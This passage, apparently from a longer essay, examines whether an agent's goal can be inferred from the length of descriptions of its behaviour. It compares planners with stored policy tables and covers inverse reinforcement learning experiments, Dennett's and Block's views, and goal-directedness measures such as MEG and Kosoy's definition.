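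Researchers haven't found a neutral language for measuring description length. Müller tried to give less weight to unnatural computers, on the grounds that they are hard for other computers to emulate, but he proved that this gives no well-defined weights for the set of all computers. He also argued that every method must leave some ambiguity, because one can always rename the objects that the strings describe. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of reference machine an outstanding problem. Its partial answer is that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding, and people may find it easier to agree on a natural encoding.

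With long objects, the constant usually stops mattering as the difference between two explanations grows. Here it matters however complicated the policy is, because Proposition 7 limits the intended pair's advantage to $c$ bits, and a change of language can easily reverse an advantage of that size. If Conjecture 9 is right and the intended pair is thousands of bits longer than the degenerate ones, a modest change of language won't make it shorter than them.

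Human intuition about how long a description is can't adequately replace a stated language. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* uses the example of Thor, who is far more complicated than Maxwell's equations but can seem like a simple explanation of lightning because people already have a working model of minds and don't count its length. "She wants to reach that square" sounds short for the same reason.

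### What looking inside adds

Propositions 7 and 8 compare explanations of behaviour. A researcher who can see inside the network has more evidence, and Appendix C of the paper gives an example in which that evidence is decisive. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice decides to call. Two exactly opposite reward functions could explain her call. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger.

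Someone who could read Alice's program could tell the two versions apart. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But reading the program works only if a variable named "chance of winning" holds that chance. A neural network's activations have no names, so the researcher has to establish what they mean.

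A researcher with black-box access knows what an agent does in every situation. With white-box access she also knows its algorithm, and with structured white-box access she knows which parts of the algorithm are its beliefs, its preferences and its procedure for choosing actions. *Learning human preferences* argues that simplicity is very effective for finding an algorithm behind known behaviour but can't show which parts are which. The degenerate pairs reappear when she labels the parts. She gets the indifferent pair if she labels almost the whole network "action selection" and leaves the preferences as a mere channel, and the greedy pair if she labels almost everything "preferences". Both labellings can be shorter than a sensible one because they need fewer boundaries between parts.

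Interchange interventions restrict these choices only if the goal varies, since a fixed target leaves nothing to swap. For goal swaps, an agent whose goal never varies during testing is therefore in the situation that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The researcher can still test smaller steps inside the planner, such as comparing columns, because their results depend on the agent's position even when the target is fixed. Finding a layer that held such a result would provide evidence of a planner, and no record of behaviour could provide that evidence.

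Varying the goal cannot rule out the negated pair. The equation $-p(-R) = p(R)$ holds for every reward function, so one negative planner, given the negated reward, produces the same policy as the original planner after every swap. If the researcher finds neurons that hold the target's coordinates, she can describe them as encoding the square the agent wants to reach or the square it wants to avoid but is perfectly bad at avoiding. Both descriptions predict the same moves. However many goals she tests, she needs an assumption about the agent's competence to choose between them.

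A policy relabelled as a goal is more vulnerable to changes in the actual goal. A comment on *Learning human preferences* gives the example of a hockey game in which the teams switch sides at the start of the second period. A description that separates each team's aim from its way of playing can cover the switch by changing which net each team attacks. A list of moves for the first period is little use in the second, when the same players want the puck at the other end. A shared planner shortens the overall description more when it serves more goals.

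## Counting bits when many goals share one planner

An old argument for inferring rewards is that they are short. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, claims that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. That claim leaves out the planner's length, so the saving depends on how many goals share the planner.

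### The break-even number

Suppose an agent pursues $n$ goals. There are $|S|$ situations it can be in, $|A|$ actions it can take and $|G|$ goals it could have. Writing out one policy table takes $\log_2|A|$ bits for each situation, so $n$ tables take

$$L_{\text{tables}} = n\,|S|\log_2|A|.$$

A planner of $L_P$ bits needs writing only once, and each goal then takes $\log_2|G|$ bits:

$$L_{\text{planner}} = L_P + n\log_2|G|.$$

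The planner gives the shorter total when

$$n > \frac{L_P}{|S|\log_2|A| - \log_2|G|}.$$

The denominator is the number of bits that each goal saves compared with its table. If it is zero or negative, no number of goals can save enough bits to offset the planner's length.

On the eight-by-eight grid, a table takes 128 bits and a target takes 6, so storing a target instead of a table saves 122 bits per goal. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the break-even point is 8.2 goals. With eight goals, the tables take 1,024 bits, while the planner and its targets take 1,048. With nine, the tables take 1,152 bits and the planner with its targets takes 1,054. For all 64 targets, the tables take 8,192 bits and the planner with its targets takes 1,384.

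The figure of 1,000 bits is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Planner's length (bits) | Goals needed for the planner to be shorter | Planner and all 64 targets (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 484 |
| 500 | 5 | 884 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1,384 |
| 2,000 | 17 | 2,384 |
| 5,000 | 41 | 5,384 |
| 10,000 | More than exist | 10,384 |

A planner longer than 7,808 bits can't pay for itself on this grid, because there are only 64 targets to share it.

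The planner's real length depends on the code used to write it. One line of Python can express the column-then-row rule in about 45 characters, or 360 bits at 8 bits per character, which would put the break-even point at three goals. A small neural network that computes the same rule with 250 weights, at 32 bits per weight, takes 8,000 bits and never breaks even against tables at 2 bits per move. That comparison is unfair, because tables stored in weights would also be much longer. A researcher has to use the same code for both explanations, and finding a suitable code for a trained network is a separate problem. The tables also need a few instructions for looking up an entry, so strictly $L_P$ should be the planner's length minus the length of those instructions.

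The planner saves more bits in larger environments. On a 16-by-16 grid, each table takes 512 bits and each target takes 8, so the 1,000-bit planner and its targets are shorter than the tables when there are two or more goals. On a 32-by-32 grid, the planner is shorter even for one goal, at 1,010 bits against 2,048. Being shorter than a written-out table shows only that the moves are regular. The one-goal result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about a single policy, because the theorem compares shortest programs rather than written-out tables.

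Trained networks can make a similar switch as the number of tasks grows. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on mixtures of tasks. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own proportions of different balls, and the network had to predict the next draw from the previous ones. It could memorise the urns from training and work out which one it was seeing, or estimate the proportions from the draws alone, which works for any urn. For a fixed length of training, the networks behaved like memorisers when there were few urns and like general estimators when there were many. The researchers found the same pattern in two other kinds of task, and explain it as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is.

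But with an intermediate number of tasks, the switch went the other way, and networks that behaved like general estimators early in training later behaved like memorisers. Memorising fits the training tasks better in these experiments, and with enough data that can outweigh its extra complexity. On the grid, the tables and the planner make identical moves, so memorising has no such advantage. Still, the lengths of the two solutions alone aren't enough to calculate when a real network will switch. Wurgaft and colleagues also compared the networks with the two strategies only by their outputs, which doesn't show how the networks stored what they had learned.

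### What an ideal compressor finds

The tables take 8,192 bits if she writes them out move by move, but they can be compressed because the moves are the same throughout each column that doesn't contain the target. Storing each shared move once takes 2 bits for each of those seven columns. Identifying the target's column takes another 3 bits, and listing its moves takes 16, for a total of 33 bits per table instead of 128. Ignoring the bits needed for decoding instructions, the 1,000-bit planner now saves space only if there are at least 38 goals, rather than nine.

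An ideal compressor can exploit every regularity, including the planner itself. Let $T_1, \dots, T_n$ be the tables for goals $g_1, \dots, g_n$. A program can contain the planner $P$ and the goals, apply the planner to every square and write down the resulting moves. So

$$K(T_1, \dots, T_n) \le K(P, g_1, \dots, g_n) + c,$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is the length of the loop that applies the planner. The loop is the same for two goals or two million, so $c$ doesn't grow with $n$. Each further goal adds the same few bits to both descriptions.

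Under Kolmogorov complexity, a compiled policy takes only a constant number of bits more than a goal followed by a planner. The planner's advantage of 6,808 bits on the grid shrinks to a few instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof for a single policy uses the same reasoning, which still holds with many goals.

A description of about 1,400 bits is strong evidence that a common rule generated the moves, because almost certainly no program much shorter than 8,192 bits could reproduce 64 tables filled in at random. But that rule could operate before the goal variable, after it, or only in a teacher whose moves the network memorised. Networks of all three kinds make the same moves, so any measure computed from the moves alone must give them the same score.

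However, Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and real compressors have limited time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this makes it a poor measure of what a real learner can get from data. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both short, so by Kolmogorov complexity the trained network contains almost no new information, although it is large and plays at a superhuman level. They propose measuring epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract, and by this measure computation can create information.

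This could restore some of the goal's advantage over a compiled policy. Pseudorandom generators are programs that expand a short secret seed into a long string that, as far as anyone knows, no reasonably fast test can distinguish from random bits. If a planner's moves were as hard to trace back to their source, every practical compressor would have to store the tables almost in full, while the goals and planner stayed short. Planning in a difficult game may be partly like this, but planning on the grid takes at most three comparisons, and even a modest compressor would detect the columns. The size of the advantage also depends on who is measuring, as Finzi and colleagues stress about information in general. If a faster computer lets the researcher find the planner inside the tables, the advantage disappears even though the network hasn't changed.

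### Restricting the code, the parts or the running time

She could leave the tables uncompressed and count 2 bits for every move. The total returns to 8,192 bits, but she then has to leave the goals uncompressed too. A reward function that assigns 1 to the target square and 0 to every other square takes 64 bits when written out square by square, which raises the break-even point from nine goals to 16. If the reward function has a separate entry for each action on each square, it takes 256 bits, twice as many as the table, and the planner never saves bits. A target takes only 6 bits because the code has an abbreviation for targets and none for tables. She could justify the abbreviation by showing that the network stores a column and a row, but then she would already know what she hoped to learn by counting.

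Another approach is to limit the size of the goal variable. Limiting the number of values it can take doesn't help, because a variable that encodes a whole table of moves needs only one value per target, as does a variable that encodes just the target. Requiring the variable to fit into six binary units would rule out a written-out table, but later layers could still use a six-bit label to look up the right moves in a stored list. So she also has to limit the size of the mechanism after the variable. A limit of 2,000 bits would exclude the full list of 4,096 moves, which takes 8,192 bits, but allow the 1,000-bit planner.

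Together, these two limits exclude both hiding places on the grid if she measures the mechanism as the network stores it. This condition matters because an ideal compressor would reduce the stored list to a planner, which would pass. The limits also need adjusting for every environment. A planner that can navigate around obstacles might need 3,000 bits, and the limit would wrongly exclude it. On a three-by-three grid, all the moves for all nine targets take only 162 bits, so a lookup table would pass.

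A penalty for running time favours tables, which are long to write but quick to run, even though the ideal compressor gets its result by ignoring time. The grid planner makes up to three comparisons per move, where a table needs one lookup. Under the logarithmic penalty that Armstrong and Mindermann consider, the extra steps add less than 2 bits, compared with a saving of 6,808. With a penalty of one bit for every step of every move, two extra steps per move would use up the whole saving after 3,404 moves.

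A planner that searches for a route is much slower. The longest journey on the grid takes 14 steps, and there are $4^{14}$ sequences of 14 moves, about 268 million. Trying them all adds only 28 bits under the logarithmic penalty. If the penalty instead grows with every computing step, the tables have the lower total after a single such search. A penalty large enough to change the result is therefore likely to rule out the planners she is looking for.

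Running time is more useful for distinguishing a compiled policy from a goal that a planner uses later. The compiled policy works out moves for all 64 squares, which can take 192 comparisons, but the agent needs only one move at each step. If the network repeats this work at every step, a penalty on total operations will count against it. But an agent that keeps the table while it walks does the work only once, and after 96 moves it has used fewer computing steps than an agent that plans each move afresh. Networks also do many operations in parallel, so working out 64 moves may take no more layers than working out one. Whether running time separates the two cases therefore depends on whether we count operations or layers, and on how long the agent keeps each goal.

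### Where the count misleads

An agent's policy tables can compress very well even if the agent doesn't plan. Suppose the context signal specifies one of the four directions and the agent always steps that way. Each policy table contains a single repeated move, so 2 bits can replace 128. This is a 64-fold reduction, compared with about 21-fold for an agent that walks to a target. The shared mechanism only copies the signal to the output, and few people would call it a planner. Ranking agents by how much their tables compress would still place this agent above one that finds routes.

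At the other extreme, a goal can be as long as its policy. Suppose an agent has to paint the floor of the grid in a pattern of four colours, and its action on each square is the colour it applies. There are $4^{64}$ possible patterns, so specifying one takes 128 bits, exactly as many as the policy table. The denominator in the break-even formula is then zero, and even a one-bit planner would never save as many bits as it adds, however many patterns shared it. It is still natural to call the painted pattern the agent's goal, but the goal and the policy table are the same list, so the bit count gives no reason to prefer either name.

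Many agents probably fall in between, because storing the answers to common problems saves time. A walking agent might store tables for its eight most frequent targets and plan its route to the other 56. The tables, the planner and all the targets together take 2,408 bits. But the agent moves exactly like one that always plans, so a count based on its moves still gives 1,384 bits and misses the tables. A researcher could detect them by changing the planner to go to the target's row first. The agent would then take new routes to 56 targets and its old routes to the other eight.

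Stored moves can also be wrong or out of date. In a two-part code, each move the planner gets wrong needs a correction, which takes 12 bits to identify the move among the 4,096 and 2 bits to give the right one. The planner saves enough bits on the grid to cover 486 corrections, so almost 12% of the agent's moves could differ from the planner's before the written-out tables became the shorter description.

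### Learning one planner from many tasks

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a computer could work out an unknown planner by watching it pursue many goals. Their experiment relied on the same idea, that one planner has to serve every task, though they didn't count bits.

Shah and colleagues generated mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Simulated demonstrators then produced a policy for each maze. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping sideways. Each type also had a noisy version, which made 12 in all. The researchers represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. Because the network is differentiable,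 they could adjust either the planner or the rewards by gradient descent until the predicted moves matched the demonstrator's.

Their method had to assume that the demonstrator planned the same way in similar mazes, since otherwise nothing learned in one would apply to another. That assumption doesn't rule out the negated pair, which fits every maze equally well. So they also had to assume either that they knew the demonstrator's rewards in some mazes or that the demonstrator was close to optimal. In the version with known rewards, they trained the planner on 7,000 mazes and inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 mazes.

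They judged each inferred reward function by planning optimally for it and measuring what share of the maximum real reward the plan earned. They also moved the walls and checked how often the inferred planner and rewards predicted the demonstrator's moves.

| Method | Real reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Moves predicted after the walls moved, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
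| Assume it is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. The last row matters most here. Without the initial training on an optimal agent, the method predicted moves in the altered mazes better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. It also predicted best for all five of the other noise-free demonstrators. Shah and colleagues penalised large weights in the planner but put no limit on the rewards, so this wasn't a full test of choosing the shortest explanation. The result does show that a shared planner can fit thousands of tasks and generalise to new walls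 even when the inferred goals are wrong.

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. With an optimal demonstrator, rewards inferred using an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% using the neural network planner learned from known rewards. Approximating the planner lost more reward than learning the biases gained. The demonstrators were also all simulated, and real people may well plan differently in different kinds of task.

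More recent methods mostly supply the missing assumption another way. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that inferring a reward requires knowing how the demonstrator's policy depends on it. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a nearly optimal planner and looks for structure that the goals share. It builds every task's reward function from a small set of basic ones, so each new goal needs only a few coefficients. In the break-even formula, this reduces the number of bits needed to describe each goal, but it does not establish whether the planner is correct.

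Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do without a planner. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. They repeated the 2019 maze experiment with 5,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for validation. For every type of demonstrator, their method did at least as well as the planner learned from known rewards, and it came close to the maximum score. They suspect that the older method lost accuracy because it had to learn a planner first and then run it backwards.

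The method works even when the agent makes no serious attempt at the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. Schwarzer and colleagues inferred rewards from these gestures and trained a new policy on those rewards. On a scale where 0 is the object's starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself, the policy averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. The link between the gestures and the goal "put the object there" came from examples with known rewards, and counting regularities in the gestures could not have revealed it.

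They also trained a version that predicts the right actions instead of the rewards, and it performed about as well. But if the environment starts to respond differently to the agent's actions, a researcher can use an inferred reward function to train a new policy, while predicted actions, much like a policy table, stay wrong until she collects new data.

It is hard to know which reward a trained agent is pursuing, because the agent can earn its training reward while pursuing something else that happened to coincide with it. A researcher usually knows the training reward and could label thousands of policies with it, but her labels would be wrong in exactly the cases she wants to detect.

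## Compression as a definition of having a goal

People who attribute goals by counting bits disagree about what a short description of an agent's behaviour shows. Some treat a short description that mentions a goal as evidence that the agent contains one, and accept that a closer look at the agent could prove them wrong. Others say that an agent has a goal if the best short description of its behaviour mentions one, whatever its internal workings turn out to be. They would therefore disagree about whether an agent has a goal if it merely stores its moves in a table and all the moves lead to one square.

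### Patterns in dots

The classic case for the second view is *Real Patterns* (1991), in which the philosopher Dennett asked whether beliefs and desires are real. He began with six pictures of 900 dots each, all printed by a program that made bars by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, then added random errors. One picture has hardly any errors, while another has so many that nobody can see the bars.

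Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture follows a simple rule except at nine dots, sending the rule and the positions of the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

Dennett argues that naming a picture "F" and sending that one letter doesn't count as compressing it. The code has to work for every possible picture of 900 dots, and a name in such a code can take as many bits as listing the dots. The same argument applies to shortening a policy table by calling it "goal 17". If every table on the eight-by-eight grid can be a goal, a name takes 128 bits, as many as the table.

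Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by assuming that it wants to win and working out a good move. The second method sometimes fails, but it takes so much less computation that Dennett counts the chess player's intentions as real patterns. His test for the dots considers only the length of the description, but here he also considers the computation needed to make a prediction.

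### A table that holds a conversation

Ten years earlier, Block had defended psychologism in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. This is the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it.

Block first makes the opposing view as strong as he can. On his improved version of the Turing test, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including ones that nobody happens to make. This version doesn't need a human judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced against machines.

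Block then describes a machine that meets the definition without thinking. Its programmers record every possible one-hour conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. There are far too many conversations for anyone to build it, but Block only needs it to be possible in principle. The machine is a policy table in which each situation is the conversation so far and each action is the next line.

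Block claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up a stored reply, aren't enough for intelligence. He doesn't require a machine to think as humans do. He imagines Martians who converse as well as humans but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

### Where Dennett and Block disagree

Dennett's and Block's views conflict over the agent that stores 64 ready-made tables for the eight-by-eight grid. A planner and 64 targets can reproduce its moves in far fewer bits than the tables take, so by Dennett's criterion, "it is heading for (2, 7)" describes a real pattern in the agent's behaviour, however the agent stores its moves. Block wrote about intelligence, but his argument extends naturally to goals. By that argument, the agent only reads out moves, so if anything was aiming at (2, 7), it was whoever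 filled in the table.

They would probably agree about the other agents on the grid. An agent whose tables are filled in at random has neither a short description nor a planner, while one that stores coordinates and compares them with its position has both. A compiled policy should satisfy Block too, because the network computes its table from the target. They disagree only about an agent that has merely stored moves that follow a regular pattern.

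Dennett anticipates this kind of objection. He prints a second set of bars by another method, starting with fuzzy clusters of dots and repeatedly sharpening their edges. He argues that even someone with good evidence of which method produced a picture can rationally ignore the difference and describe the picture as bars. He contrasts this with Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also appears among structures in their brains.

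On a view like Fodor's, a short description can be strong evidence of something further. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that most lookup tables are incompressible, so one that compresses well almost certainly came from a rule. If that rule operated only in a teacher, someone who treats brevity as evidence can still accept that the network has no goal of its own. Someone who defines having a goal by brevity has to say that the network has one, even if it has no moves for a target that training left out.

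There are also good arguments for the definition. People predicted each other by assuming goals long before anyone knew how brains work. Dennett adds that a system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it, as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics. Anyone who requires an agent to contain a planner also has to say how far inside to look, because each step of the planner could itself be a small lookup table.

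Dennett accepts that two observers might describe the same woman's beliefs and desires differently and both predict her behaviour well, while making different mistakes. One might expect her to kill herself while the other doesn't. If she does, the second can still treat her death as one of the errors he had allowed for, and Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about whose description is correct. That is hard to accept for a researcher who wants to know what an agent will do in a rare but dangerous situation.

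A short description isn't enough to define having a goal, since a picture of bars can be described briefly and has no goals. The description also has to explain behaviour by what the agent is trying to achieve, and do better than some alternative. Researchers have proposed several measures that make these requirements precise.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is something that optimises a utility function, which scores outcomes. They start with equal odds and update on the outputs $y$ that the system gives to inputs $x$:

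$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $M_d$ is the average probability that the devices under consideration assign to the outputs, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand. $M_g$ is the same average for agents. Each agent usually takes one of the best actions for its goal but sometimes makes a mistake, and the formula averages over all possible error rates.

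The test used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only goals allowed. Each device chose its next move from its previous move and the contents of the next cell, which gives 24 situations and $4^{24}$ possible tables assigning a move to each situation. The results below are negative log-likelihoods in natural logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | More probable |
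|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Going straight to a balloon made the agent explanation about 940 times more probable than the device explanation. The random walk was the only close result, with a probability of 0.92 for the device explanation. The agent that changed balloons counted as an agent only because the researchers allowed goals to switch. Without switching, its score was 92.14, and the device explanation would have been the better one.

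None of these devices could store a move for each position, so the experiment didn't include the kind of policy table that causes the problem here. We can apply the formula to the eight-by-eight grid, with the 64 targets as goals and devices that respond to the agent's square. If the agent walks from (1, 1) to (8, 8), seven steps east and then seven north, a device has to specify 14 separate moves, which takes 28 bits. The agent explanation takes at most 17 bits: 6 for the target, 7 for choosing east when north was equally good, and about 4 for the possibility of mistakes. The odds are about 2,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, even if the walker has no planner and reads every move from a table.

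These odds depend on the short list of goals. If the list instead contains all $4^{64}$ policies, relabelled as goals and weighted equally, the agent explanation also takes 28 bits. The probability of an agent is then one half, so the walk provides no evidence for or against an agent.

Orseau and colleagues also consider applying the usual simplicity prior to all computable devices. A device can then contain a complete planner, so the agent explanation's advantage is at most roughly the planner's length. They suggest that counting computing time as well would help, because it would penalize a device for the time it spends planning. Their agents' planning time isn't counted, though, and they warn that everything may then look like an agent if any device can be rewritten as one. They propose counting each bit of the goal twice, so that a 128-bit table would count as 256 bits in a goal but only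 128 in a device.

### Goals that are simpler than the policy

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition in which the goal's length counts against it. Let $U$ be a utility function and $\zeta$ the agent's prior, meaning its initial beliefs about the environment. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if, for some $U$ and $\zeta$, every policy $\pi'$ that is expected to achieve at least as much utility satisfies

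$$C(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g.$$

$C$ measures complexity as a weighted sum of the program's length, the memory needed to prepare and run it, and the logarithms of its preparation and running times. The $D_{KL}$ term penalizes peculiar beliefs by measuring how far the agent's beliefs are from a standard simplicity prior $\zeta_0$. A policy scores highly if there is some simple goal at which nothing simple could do as well.

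This definition excludes the relabelled policy without restricting the class of goals. A reward function that pays the agent for following its own table is about as complex as the table, so $C(U) \approx C(\pi)$. The policies that do as well on this reward include the policy itself, so $g$ can't be much above zero. A policy with a high score must therefore be much more complex than the goal that gives it that score. Another participant in the discussion objected that any policy can be written as the optimum of such a reward, and Kosoy replied that the definition rejects those rewards because they are as complex as the policy.

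Kosoy first thought that program length alone couldn't produce such a gap, because "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is a short description of the policy. According to a later correction, $\zeta_0$ adds no complexity under the definition but isn't computable, so there may be no finite program that finds the best policy for it. In the version that counts only program length, a perfectly goal-directed policy has an infinite score and no computer can run it.

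Ordinary planners do less well on this definition. The column-then-row rule is a short program, so on the grid the best policy for a target is only slightly more complex than the target. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that ADAM, a later measure of agency, may similarly give low scores to some very agentic programs, because explicit optimisation algorithms have low complexity. Counting computing time helps if planning is hard, but on the grid a logarithmic term for time adds little.

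The size of a stored table makes no difference, because the definition compares policies and ignores how any particular network stores them. Kosoy also conjectured that sufficiently intelligent policies have well-defined goals, which would limit the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Kosoy later judged the formal version of this conjecture probably false. Kosoy left some questions open, including how hard $g$ is to compute.

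### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a goal improves predictions compared with random guessing. For each level of success at a goal, they take the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. In standard decision problems, a single number $\beta$ identifies each of these policies. At zero the policy is random, at large positive values it nearly always takes the best action, and at large negative values the worst. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, uses the value that best predicts the agent's actions $a_t$ in situations $s_t$:

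$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big].$$

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit per choice. MEG is a compression measure because better predictions allow shorter codes, but it doesn't count the length of the goal's description.

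The result therefore depends heavily on which goals are allowed. With the relabelled reward, every deterministic policy on the grid gets the maximum score of 2 bits per move. The real target gets less, because a reward for arriving quickly doesn't predict whether the agent will go east or north when both bring it closer. If every reward function were allowed, the policy table would score higher than the target.

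MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally directed towards its own actions. They address this by choosing which variables the goal may depend on and leaving out the actions, for example by scoring only the states the agent reaches. They mention a penalty for complex goals as an alternative.

This restriction excludes some policies that a table can easily store. Suppose an agent walks clockwise around a block of four squares. At the south-west square it chooses the north-west square over the south-east one, and at the north-east square it chooses the south-east square over the north-west one. If rewards depend only on squares, then for a given amount of time left, each square has the same value wherever the agent comes from. The north-west square can't be worth both more and less than the south-east one, so no such reward makes the whole policy uniquely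 best. The restriction has to cover sequences of squares too, because two successive squares usually reveal the move between them, and a goal defined on pairs of squares could therefore contain most of the table.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that blows the agent towards it 30% of the time. The agent gets 10 points on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues scored each policy against the true reward and against the best reward function that a small neural network could find for the squares.

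In one experiment, a policy deviated at random at rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. As the rate rose, the policy's score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 to 0.008, and its score for the learned reward fell from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.09. The learned reward fitted the policy better than the true reward at every rate, so a high score doesn't show that the researcher has found the reward behind the policy.

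In the other experiment, they widened the goal and scored the optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The learned reward kept a high score because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and a reward for only those squares predicts the policy better. With one goal square, the learned reward did worse than the true one. The search for a reward can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound.

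MEG also gives the same score to an agent that reliably reaches a target and one that reliably does as badly as possible at reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. That separates the two agents, but it still means inferring what each one wants from its behaviour.

### What behaviour leaves out

Orseau and colleagues calculate their score from a record of moves, Kosoy from a policy, and MacDermott and colleagues from a policy and its environment. None of these measures uses a network's weights or activations, so a planner and a set of stored tables get the same score if they produce the same moves. Block would say that the measures leave out the deciding fact, which is how the system produces its moves.

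This may not matter for prediction. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and useful to an opponent. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

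The reply is weaker if the agent will face situations that nobody has tested. A stored table may fail on a target that training left out, where a planner would succeed. A measure could detect this difference in behaviour if the researcher included new targets. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes an agent only under the conditions in which they measure it, and they suggest that intervening on the environment could help distinguish real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour. No such test would expose a table that, like the one in Block's machine, has a correct move for every possible situation. The difference between that table and a planner would matter only to someone who wanted to change the agent.

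*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both MEG and attempts to find goals inside networks, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The scores do depend on which goals and variables the researcher allows, but once she has fixed them, her predictions can succeed or fail. Dennett makes a similar point about astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere but have never got rich by betting on them.

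MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend MEG to goals that depend on a network's hidden states, its internal activations. MEG would then use the kind of evidence that Block considers essential, but the original problem could return. If a hidden state already encodes the agent's next move, a utility function can reward the agent for ending up where that move leads, and almost any deterministic policy would get a high score again.

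## How the translation between network and model can supply the goal

Researchers use an alignment map to find a goal variable in a network. The bit counts for the grid included the goal and the planner but not the map. Omitting the map matters little if it only rotates the coordinates, as it did for the small network that computes AND. But a more complicated map can contain a planner, or even the moves themselves, and then finding a 6-bit goal proves little about the network.

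### From rocks to networks

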